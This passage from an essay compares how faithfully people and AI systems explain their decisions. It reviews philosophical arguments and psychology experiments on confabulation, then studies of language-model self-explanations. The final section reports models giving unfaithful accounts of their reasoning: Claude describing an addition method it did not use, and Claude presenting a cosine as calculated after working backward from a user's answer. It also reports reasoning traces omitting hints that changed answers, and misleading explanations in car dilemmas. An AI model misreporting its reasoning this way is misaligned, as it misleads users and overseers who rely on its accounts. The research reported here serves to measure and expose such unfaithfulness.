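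Hill therefore denies that asking more of AI is a double standard. Hill would judge people and AI systems alike by how stable, uniform and safe the hidden part of their decision-making is. If a new kind of human appeared who changed as fast as AI systems do and cared as little about other people's concerns as AI might, nobody should trust them with important decisions either.

Hill's argument is much stronger for a system that pursues goals on its own in situations nobody has tested than for a bank's scoring model. AI systems as a class are diverse, but a bank usually runs one version of one scoring model at a time. That model may well treat applicants more uniformly than the bank's loan officers do, and the bank can test it on thousands of old applications before using it. The kind of transparency people ask for also matters. The reasons that Zerilli and colleagues recommend would not expose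 the processes that worry Hill, so answering Hill would require some inspection or testing of the system itself.

### Scale, blame and group decisions

Zerilli and colleagues consider several other differences between people and software that might justify a double standard.

One argument for requiring AI systems to explain more than people do is that a single program can decide the fate of millions of people. Those who reject a separate standard for AI reply that a national supreme court can too, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. They would require regular performance checks for decisions such as parole or medical screening, whether a person or an AI system makes them, and accept a simple certificate of competence where little is at stake.

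This is reasonable, but it may require more of software than it first appears to. A prejudiced loan officer who handles 200 applications a year can harm at most 200 people. If the bank uses one model for all 100,000 of its applications, the same prejudice affects every one. The model's closest human equivalent is whoever sets the bank's lending policy. Under Zerilli and colleagues' rule, the bank should therefore have to explain the model more thoroughly than it had to explain the officer's decisions.

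Another difference is that a person who makes a bad decision may lose their job or go to prison, while a program can't. Zerilli and colleagues reply that society threatens people with punishment because they are tempted to behave badly, and programs aren't. But this leaves out the company behind the program. A lender, for example, may be tempted to choose a model that is profitable but unfair. Kleinberg and colleagues call the people who build algorithms the "Achilles' heel" of those algorithms.

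People also make many important decisions in committees, where they have to justify themselves to each other. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this guarantees good reasons. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason. They admit that an office queue is not much like a public committee. Their better reply is that comparing AI systems with committees is uneven, because a person deciding alone would also look less transparent than a committee.

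### Design faults and features that nobody can name

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) describe two kinds of situation in which they think software should meet a higher standard of explanation than people.

The first is a fault in the design. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed and killed 189 people. An automatic system that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor. The sensor malfunctioned and sent a false reading, so the system pushed the nose down. In Dennett's intentional terms, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That description gives little help to an engineer who wants to prevent another crash. She needs to know that the design let one broken sensor bring down an aircraft.

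Some human behaviour also calls for this kind of explanation. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than any belief or aim would. But scientists can't yet trace most human decisions to the wiring of the brain, whereas engineers can often trace what a program did to its design. People also choose how software works and can change it, which makes them more responsible for its decisions than for other people's.

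Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude from this that people should by default require more explanation from software than from humans, as long as the burden is reasonable. They accept exceptions, such as when the requirement would block a powerful but opaque system that could lead to a breakthrough.

Zerilli and colleagues wrote that explanations in terms of reasons should be preferred to ones about a system's "architectural innards". That suits a refused customer, who has little use for details of how the system is built. But the Boeing case shows that they should have made an exception for crash investigators, who need a different kind of explanation.

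Günther and Kasirzadeh's second situation involves what they call a proper black box. They imagine a program that decides whether a picture contains a dog. It takes in 1,200 numbers, each giving the colour of one pixel, and combines some of them into a feature such as

$$x_1^7\cdot\frac{1}{x_2^3}\cdot x_4\cdot\sqrt[3]{x_5}.$$

The program may recognise dogs very well with this feature, but the feature doesn't correspond to "has four legs" or any other concept a person would have. Dennett thought it made sense to attribute beliefs to a system only if this helped to predict what it would do. Nobody can say what belief this feature represents, so attributing one wouldn't help to predict anything. A true counterfactual might not help either. Perhaps the program would have found a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but the same change might make no difference to the next picture.

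An explanation tool could offer an approximate reason in ordinary words. Günther and Kasirzadeh object that nobody could know whether that reason matched a feature that nobody can interpret. They conclude that people can explain only the design of systems with such features.

This is a serious problem for the claim that AI systems can give the same sorts of reasons as people, but a weaker argument for holding them to a higher standard. If the law requires a loan officer to give a reason and a program can't give one, an equal standard already rules the program out. Explaining the program's design wouldn't change that, since a refused customer can do nothing with a formula like the one above. Günther and Kasirzadeh are also a little too pessimistic about checking. The Harvard group's test on altered cases doesn't require anyone to interpret a feature, though agreement would show only that the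 tool predicts the answers well.

### Reasons that regulate later conduct

The arguments so far treat an explanation as a report on a past decision. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that when people give reasons, they also commit themselves to how they will act in the future.

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and says he lacked relevant experience. Even if that wasn't what really influenced her, her colleagues will now expect her to treat experience as important, and will criticise her if she hires someone equally inexperienced the following week. If she adjusts her later decisions to avoid criticism, the reason she gave starts to influence what she does. Peters calls this the regulative function of reasons, and cites experiments in which people later kept to choices that researchers had tricked them into defending.

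An explanation tool does not influence the system it explains. Peters imagines a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The program relies on their ethnicity, but because ethnicity correlates with age in the records, the tool gives age as the reason. This explanation may correctly predict many of the program's answers, but it will stay false until a programmer notices. By contrast, a person who gave age as the reason would tend to start using it.

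Designers could in principle make the program follow the tool's simple explanations. But they use complex programs because these are often more accurate than simple rules, and a program constrained in this way would lose that advantage.

Peters also argues that an expert such as a doctor may reach a diagnosis by intuition and be unable to say how, but that the intuition may come from rules she learned explicitly as a student and applied until they became habits. Her hidden process then began with reasoning, which is usually not true of a program that found its own patterns in data. Peters accepts that people can absorb stereotypes in the same way.

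If Peters is right, it is risky to design AI systems to give humanlike reasons, as Zerilli and colleagues recommend. People may assume that the system will keep to those reasons, as a person would try to do, and so trust it more than they should. A warning could correct this, but it might also lead them to ignore a system that is usually right.

Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems, and knew of no study that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. Part of the case for human consistency is that people rarely accuse each other of inconsistency, which is weak evidence in hiring and lending because a rejected applicant doesn't see the other applicants' files. Even a court might not spot an inconsistency in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a firm with 10 hires and 20 relevant qualifications.

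A commitment about the future also doesn't help someone who has already received a false explanation. The loan officer who disliked a customer's accent refused her a loan and told her that eight months in her job was too short. If he now applies that rule to everyone, his decisions become more predictable. But the customer still doesn't know why he refused her, and he will refuse other people because of a rule he made up to hide a prejudice.

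### If AI explanations became more accurate than people's

Some of these arguments depend on how good human and AI explanations are now. Zerilli and colleagues' case for an equal standard begins with the claim that AI is about as transparent as people. If AI explanations became clearly more accurate, that claim would understate what AI can do, and the equal standard would be harder to defend. Similarly, they write that a double standard would probably be justified if AI systems became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because there would be little reason to use such systems if they were no better than people.

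The problem of proper black boxes would disappear for any system that could give an accurate explanation in ordinary terms. Peters's argument would also be much weaker, because it relies on people gradually making their inaccurate explanations true. An accurate explanation is already true, so a customer can rely on it next time if the bank keeps the same model. She would still have no protection if the bank replaced the model, because the new one would not have to use the same reasons.

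Better explanations would only partly answer the arguments about risk. Suppose a system explained 99 of every 100 decisions correctly, but gave a plausible false reason for the one decision that no human would have made. Its explanations would be more accurate than most people's, yet Hill's worry would remain. Scale would also matter, because a bank with 100,000 applications a year would still give 1,000 false explanations at an error rate of 1%.

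The arguments from feasibility and responsibility don't require AI explanations to be worse than human ones. Kleinberg and colleagues ask firms to keep records because software makes it possible to answer questions that a person can't. Günther and Kasirzadeh ask more of designers because designers control how the software works. Both arguments would still hold if AI explanations improved, and would probably become stronger, because a company that could explain its decisions accurately and cheaply would have less excuse for not doing so. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that AI systems might have to explain more because people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive questions about their minds.

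## How accurately people explain their own choices

Much of the argument over standards depends on how often the reasons people give match what influenced them. The claim that they often don't goes back largely to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which the Harvard group cited. Later experiments have supported part of the claim and shown that the rest was overstated.

### Reasons that people infer

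Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a bargain store near Ann Arbor, Michigan, and asked shoppers which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but hardly anyone noticed. Shoppers chose them 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the time, from left to right, according to Wilson's *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002).

When the researchers asked for reasons, the shoppers praised the knit, sheerness or elasticity of the pair they had picked, and nobody mentioned its position on the table. Asked directly whether position had mattered, everyone but one woman said no. She was taking three psychology courses and had just learned about such effects, but she had chosen the second pair from the left, so she was probably wrong to think that position had influenced her.

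In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight tests of this kind, memorising the words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the words, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

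People also blame things that had no effect. Nisbett ran a power saw outside a room where students were watching a film, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. They rated the film no lower than students who had watched it without the noise. Wilson admits that he and Nisbett had also wrongly guessed that the noise would lower the ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, based on theories that most people in their culture share, rather than by observing the actual cause. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have thought about why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked that no one she strongly disliked was there.

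If this is right, a stranger should be able to explain a person's choice about as well as that person can. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgment.

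The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers and the outsiders both correctly identified what influenced the intelligence ratings, because most people have a fair idea of what makes someone look intelligent. The readers were wrong about what influenced their other three ratings, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes.

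This striking result is about averages, because each reader saw only one version of the file and the researchers could measure only how a fact affected the whole group. If one reader knew something about her own thinking that set her apart from the others, averaging would hide it. Each correlation is also based on only five facts.

Nor do these experiments show how often everyday explanations are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson say openly that they picked situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. (They add that they were bad at picking them. Most of the influences they expected to work had no effect.)

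### Reasons for choices that people never made

When an experiment plants an influence on people's choices, researchers can rarely tell which people it affected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to avoid this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*.

Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After each choice in these pairs, he laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across, so the participant picked up the face they had just rejected. He then asked them why they had chosen it.

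The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked. The others noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. Including every swap that anyone might have identified in the interview afterwards raises the figure to at most 26%. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but they did no better when the faces looked very different from each other. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a trick. The researchers call the failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

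Some participants gave reasons that could apply only to the face they were holding, not the one they had chosen. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. That reason can't have produced the choice, so it is clearly confabulation. A few people praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so some of them must have kept a trace of their real reason. Many other answers, such as "she has a nice face", would have fitted either photograph.

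The researchers also asked for reasons after some honest trials. Raters who did not know which reasons came from honest trials found the two sets equally detailed, emotional and confident. So a listener can't use confidence or detail to tell a real reason from an invented one.

Johansson and colleagues raise a more radical possibility, that people confabulate even about choices nobody has tampered with. Their experiment can't settle this, because someone might report her reasons truthfully after an ordinary choice and invent them only when an experimenter hands her the wrong picture. The choices were also quick and unimportant, and the researchers have no doubt that most people would have caught the swaps if told to look for them.

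### Whether the tests were fair

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson had asked the wrong questions at the wrong time. In their model, people can report what they paid attention to while it is still in short-term memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind at one moment. If people are asked about something they never paid attention to, they have to work out an answer, much as an outsider would. The best method is to have people think aloud while they decide, and the next best is to ask them straight afterwards what they were thinking as they decided.

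Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed did neither. In one, the experimenter told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why they thought this was. Participants could not answer that from memory, because they were not thinking about the average participant at the time.

People explain their choices well under better conditions. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people stated a sorting rule before placing each card, then put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people gave reasons after placing each card, and the reasons fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. The second result is weaker evidence, since a reason made up afterwards would fit too. Both tasks also involved following explicit rules, which is about the easiest kind of thinking to report.

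Psychologists disagree about what an experiment from 1931 shows. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most of them soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third said that the hint had helped. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the answer in several steps did mention the hint. The people who didn't mention it had found the answer all at once, which left nothing in memory to report. Nisbett and Wilson stress that when Maier showed some people a useless hint first, all of them credited it and denied that the real one had played any part.

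*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) sets out four requirements for a fair test of what people know about their decisions. Irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to look sensible, should not affect the answers. The questions should be about what actually drove the decision. People should be asked during the decision or immediately after it, and they should have the same cues in front of them as when they decided.

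Newell and Shanks think the stocking experiment fails the second requirement. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and prefers each new pair if it is no worse than the last. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the far right. She is still correct to say she was comparing quality, since position affected her choice only by setting the order of comparison. They compare calling this an unconscious influence of position to saying that a woman who rents the flat she saw on Thursday was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical article from 2025, also argues that sceptical readings of the experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

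This argument supports the shoppers' self-knowledge but does little to defend their explanations. A shopper who praised the superior knit of her pair named a difference that did not exist. If the researchers had moved that pair to the left, she would probably have chosen another one, and they could not have predicted this from her answer. Similarly, a manager who compares several equally good job applicants in this way may honestly say that he judged them on merit. The applicant he interviewed first would still want to know that the interview order determined his choice.

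Newell and Shanks also cite experiments from the 1980s in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could, which contradicts the claim that a stranger does just as well.

By then Wilson had withdrawn part of the original argument. He now accepts that people have privileged access, meaning information about their own processing that an outside observer lacks, whenever conscious thoughts cause what they do, and writes that "the Nisbett and Wilson argument was wrong about such cases". If a customer orders a chicken sandwich because she thinks it would be healthier than a burger, she knows why she ordered it. But she may not know that she had the thought because she passed an obese stranger that morning. Wilson still believes that conscious thought causes much less of people's behaviour than they suppose.

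### A test with a hundred choices

To determine how much people know about their own choices, researchers need a way to measure what each person actually did. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They ran five studies with 1,144 Americans, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers.

In the first two studies, each participant made 100 choices between two imaginary rental homes. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as its size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third study, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and what method they had used to decide.

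The researchers then worked out the real answers from the choices. The textbook method gives each home the value

$$V=\sum_{k=1}^{9}w_k x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the home's score on attribute $k$, from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is the weight the person puts on that attribute. The person picks the home with the higher value. But people often take shortcuts. They may look at only one attribute, or treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or notice only which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much.

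Suppose a woman choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. By the textbook method, A scores higher, with 0.415 against 0.405. If she treats the two attributes as equally important, B scores higher, with 1.2 against 0.7. We can tell little about her method from a single choice, but over 100 choices the methods produce different patterns, and a computer can find the weights and the method that fit best.

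For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine weights that person reported and the nine that fitted their choices. Paid observers then looked at all of one person's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
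| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named their full method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Average correlation for paid observers | about 0.63 | no observers | about 0.32 |

About 17% of people would have named the right method by chance. Most people got some part of their method wrong, but they knew a good deal about what had mattered to them. They also knew more than observers who had studied every choice they made, which is hard to explain if people only apply shared theories or watch their own behaviour. Morris and colleagues admit that the advantage could come from other private knowledge, such as memories of earlier house-hunting. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate.

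The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the home-rental test to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80, and senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the specialists predicted almost exactly how many people would name their method correctly.

People varied widely in how accurately they described their choices, from almost perfectly to worse than chance. The method a person used, how well the model fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions together explained no more than about a quarter of this variation. Neither tests of attention and reasoning nor questionnaires about how well people thought they knew themselves predicted who would do well.

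Several features of the test made choices easier to explain. Participants saw every attribute listed, which is rare in real decisions. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. In the studies of homes, about half of the participants relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the second row of the table shows that the others did nearly as well.

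The test also could not detect the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson studied. Because the researchers shuffled which home appeared on which side, any preference for the right-hand home, like the shoppers' preference for the right-hand stockings, would have shown up only as noise. A participant could have scored well by reporting her weights correctly, without knowing that the screen layout also affected her.

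Farber's undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table* (2026), found a less encouraging result for food choices. In it, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes. Only 12.9% correctly named the attribute that mattered most in their choices, and guessing would have given about 11%. But 27 choices are few for estimating the weights of nine attributes. Morris and colleagues used 100 because simulations had shown they needed that many. For more than half the participants, Farber could not find any systematic strategy that matched their choices, so some of the mismatch may be due to measurement error rather than poor self-knowledge.

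### What professionals say about their judgements

Training might make judges, doctors and loan officers better than shoppers at explaining their choices. Most early research on professionals' self-knowledge studied clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. The psychologists diagnosed patients from scores on a personality test, and the stockbrokers rated shares from figures such as earnings and growth prospects. Both groups then stated how much weight they had given each score or figure, and researchers compared these stated weights with the weights that best fitted the participants' judgements.

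Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed these studies in 1971 and found serious discrepancies in every one that allowed a comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that nearly all the studies showed at least some agreement, which they had found almost nowhere else.

Nisbett and Wilson thought training explained why clinical psychologists could describe fairly well how they made their judgements. A clinical psychologist learns that a high score on the schizophrenia scale points to severe illness, and she could recite that rule before seeing a patient. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions staff and car mechanics to be reasonably accurate for the same reason. As a test, they suggested asking a stockbroker how much weight a colleague gives each factor. If that answer predicts the stockbroker's own judgements as well as his account of himself does, he is remembering what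 he learned and not observing how he thinks.

Whether an explanation comes from introspection may not matter to the person who receives it. If a loan officer follows the bank's rules and recites them, he accurately describes how he decided either way. But if he departs from the rules without noticing, he will still recite them, and his explanation will be wrong in the cases where a customer has most reason to complain.

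Professionals may also know what they looked at without knowing how they used it. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who knows which features of a breast scan she bases her diagnosis on, but is wrong about how she combines them. Ericsson and Simon's model helps explain why practice makes experts' skills harder to describe. A judgement that has become automatic leaves few intermediate steps in memory, and even chess grandmasters thinking aloud tend to leave out what they recognise at once.

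The studies of psychologists and stockbrokers checked professionals' stated weights only for the figures the researchers had supplied, so they could not reveal the influence of anything else, such as a patient's accent. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious résumés introduced an influence but did not ask employers for their reasons. To test the fidelity of professionals' explanations, researchers need to introduce an influence and also ask for reasons. They could give doctors matched case files that differ in one detail that should not matter, ask them to explain their diagnoses, and see whether the doctors whose diagnoses it changes mention it.

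### When a person's explanation has fidelity

Nisbett and Wilson and their critics both expect a person to be right about a factor she clearly had in mind when she decided. Nisbett and Wilson add that she must be likely to expect that factor to matter, and that there should be few other plausible factors that had no effect. For example, if a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will know why he dislikes the stranger.

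A loan officer who follows a short checklist and explains his decision the same afternoon meets these conditions fairly well. The experiment on rented homes suggests that he could also say roughly how much each item counted. He is much less likely to know whether he was influenced by the order in which he read the files, or by an applicant's posture and tone of voice. Nisbett and Wilson think people are particularly bad at noticing the effect of something that did not happen, such as an applicant failing to smile. Morris and colleagues warn that people may prefer not to know about an influence, or not to admit it, when it is a prejudice.

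How accurately people explain a choice also depends on what they are asked. Of the three questions that the Harvard group said an explanation might answer, people are best placed to answer the one about the main factors. Ericsson and Simon point out that nobody can remember how they would have decided if the facts had been different, because it never happened. So when a customer asks whether she would have got the loan with two more years in her job, the officer can answer reliably only if he was applying a rule that covers the case. He can reliably explain why he treated two applicants differently only if he was applying such a rule or compared their files at the time.

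Nisbett and Wilson expect people's explanations to become less accurate over time, as people forget what was in front of them and increasingly give the explanation anyone would give. The Harvard group's doctor, who first explains her diagnosis in court, is therefore a poor example of the human strength in the group's table. She will certainly have an explanation by then, but a note of her thinking made on the day of the diagnosis would be much better evidence.

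## How accurately language models explain their own answers

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly adding a likely next word. It learned to do this from human writing, in which people often explain themselves, and later training rewarded replies that users or graders preferred. Neither kind of training normally compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer. A model can therefore learn to write explanations that look good without learning to report how it reached its answer.

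In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini wrote that it had jotted down words and phrases, pictured the animals on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times, though it has no means of reading aloud. Comșa and Shanahan think the description most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

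### A sum done one way and described another

Researchers can sometimes find out part of what a model actually did by tracing which of its internal components influenced the answer. When Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it found two calculations running side by side. One estimates the total at somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce the answer, 95.

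When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn to add this way, and it gives the right total, but the model had used a different method. It learned that method by getting better at predicting numbers and learned the description from people's descriptions of addition, and nothing in its training connected the two.

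The researchers checked their finding on a text where the same last digits led the model to predict the year 1995. When they replaced the component for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Their method misses much of what happens inside a model, and they mostly reported cases where it worked well.

They also found an explanation that did have fidelity. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude calculated the square root of 64, as its written steps indicated. In a harder problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. It gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had worked it out, but the tracing showed that it had divided the user's answer by 5.

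### Hints that models use but don't mention

Claude's written steps are a reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. The model takes in what it has already written as it continues, so a trace can help produce the answer. An explanation written afterwards can't, so a trace has a better chance of fidelity. Researchers have tested traces by planting influences, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with people.

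In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models followed the pattern. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts that their reasoning traces did not mention influences of this kind. Similarly, shoppers in the stockings study favoured the pair on the right but praised the knit.

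Developers have since trained many models to write long reasoning traces. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

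*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests whether a model's reasoning trace mentions a hint that changed its answer. Suppose a model answers A to a question with no hint. The tester asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, which the tester picked at random from the other options. If the model now answers C, the hint very probably changed its answer, and a second model checks whether the trace mentions the professor.

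Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without a hint, then compare the two answers to see whether the hint affected the model's answer, although a model may occasionally change its answer for no apparent reason. This is an improvement on experiments with people, who would remember a question if they saw it twice.

Young repeated Chen and colleagues' test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers. Traces included an acknowledgment of the hint for 39.7% of these answers from the worst model and 89.9% from the best, so the low figures for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 don't hold for all models. The rate also varied by type of hint and was only 53.9%, for example, when a user had suggested the answer.

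A cruder keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what the trace contains. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

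All these percentages are rough. Young found that when the same 10,276 answers were classified in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

### Whether an omission is a falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a trace unfaithful just because it omits the hint. A trace compresses an enormous computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out. A trace that omits the hint is incomplete, but the reasons it does give may still have influenced the answer.

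Researchers tested three small models, which failed to mention a hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then replaced each of these supposedly unfaithful reasoning traces with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. In those cases the trace had helped to produce the answer. For example, if the hint was a professor's opinion that the answer was C, it may have led the model to look for arguments for C, and those arguments may then have led it to C.

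Their other main argument is less convincing. They had the models write many traces for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one model, 16 attempts were enough in close to 90% of cases when the hint came from the professor. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of what looks like unfaithfulness is just incompleteness. But if only 13% of a model's traces mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is

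$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}\approx 0.89.$$

Someone who asks for an explanation normally gets one rather than 16. And extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a pattern of black squares or a piece of hidden data.

The objection shows that hint tests can't prove a whole trace false, but it doesn't justify omitting the hint. The hint was one of the main factors, since it made the difference between A and C. Without it, a reader will wrongly conclude that the other reasons were decisive.

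### How well explanations predict other answers

Hint tests also work only when hints change a model's answers, and Mayne and colleagues point out that this happens less and less with newer models. Their own test avoids this problem by measuring how much a self-explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related case.

Researchers gave 18 models questions from seven public datasets. Most asked for a forecast or a diagnosis, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. One dataset contained moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five language models then acted as observers and predicted the original model's answer to a case that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each dataset.

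Mayne and colleagues call their measure normalized simulatability gain. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, then

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}.$$

Suppose the observers get 70% of the cases right without explanations and 80% with them. The gain is

$$\frac{0.80-0.70}{1-0.70}=\frac{0.10}{0.30}\approx 33\%.$$

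The explanations reduced the observers' errors from 30 to 20 out of 100 cases, a reduction of one third. If the observers had started at 50% accuracy, the same 10-point improvement would have removed only a fifth of their errors. The improvement is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 14 predictions and spoiled four that were right before.

The explanations helped for all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which gives gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain across models was highest for diabetes diagnoses (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

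Even the best explanations left most of the errors in place. Some of these errors had other causes. No one can perfectly predict a model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma from a question can change the answer. But Mayne and colleagues wrote their cases from templates, which limits accidental differences in wording. They also calculated how well an ideal observer, who knew the model's most common answer to every question, could do. For two models, this observer would have reached gains of 78% and 91%, compared with about 35% for the real observers.

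Some explanations misled observers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers who read it made the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A loan applicant who makes changes based on an explanation and then reapplies is relying on this kind of prediction.

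In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the principle still favoured going straight on, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

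Misleading explanations don't seem to come mainly from models hiding prejudice. In most of the data, facts other than sex and race were most closely linked to misleading explanations. When the task was to predict people's incomes, those facts were education and occupation. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts that matter most to a task.

An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers without describing how the model produces them. Anyone who believed Claude's account of carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answers to other simple sums. But an engineer who relied on that account to find a fault in the model's arithmetic would be checking a process the model doesn't use.

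Explanations written after the answer may also be less useful than traces. Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a similar test on three small models that answered questions about short passages. Explanations written afterwards raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 points, compared with 18.4 to 24.0 points for traces. Much of the gain from traces came from what they contained about the passage. A trace by Meta's Llama model improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

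### Whether larger models explain themselves better

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, from September 2026, found a strong effect of model size. It covers ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In one of its two tasks, each model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, then edited each review as little as possible to reverse its own label. The flip rate is the share of edited reviews that the model then gave the opposite label.

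The correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points. (That can't continue for long. Going from 1 billion parameters to 64 billion takes six doublings, which would already add 72 points.)

Mayne and colleagues found a steady improvement with size among the Qwen 3 models and an upward trend among Google's Gemma 3 models, but no clear trend among the commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Earlier studies they cite found positive, mixed and negative effects of size.

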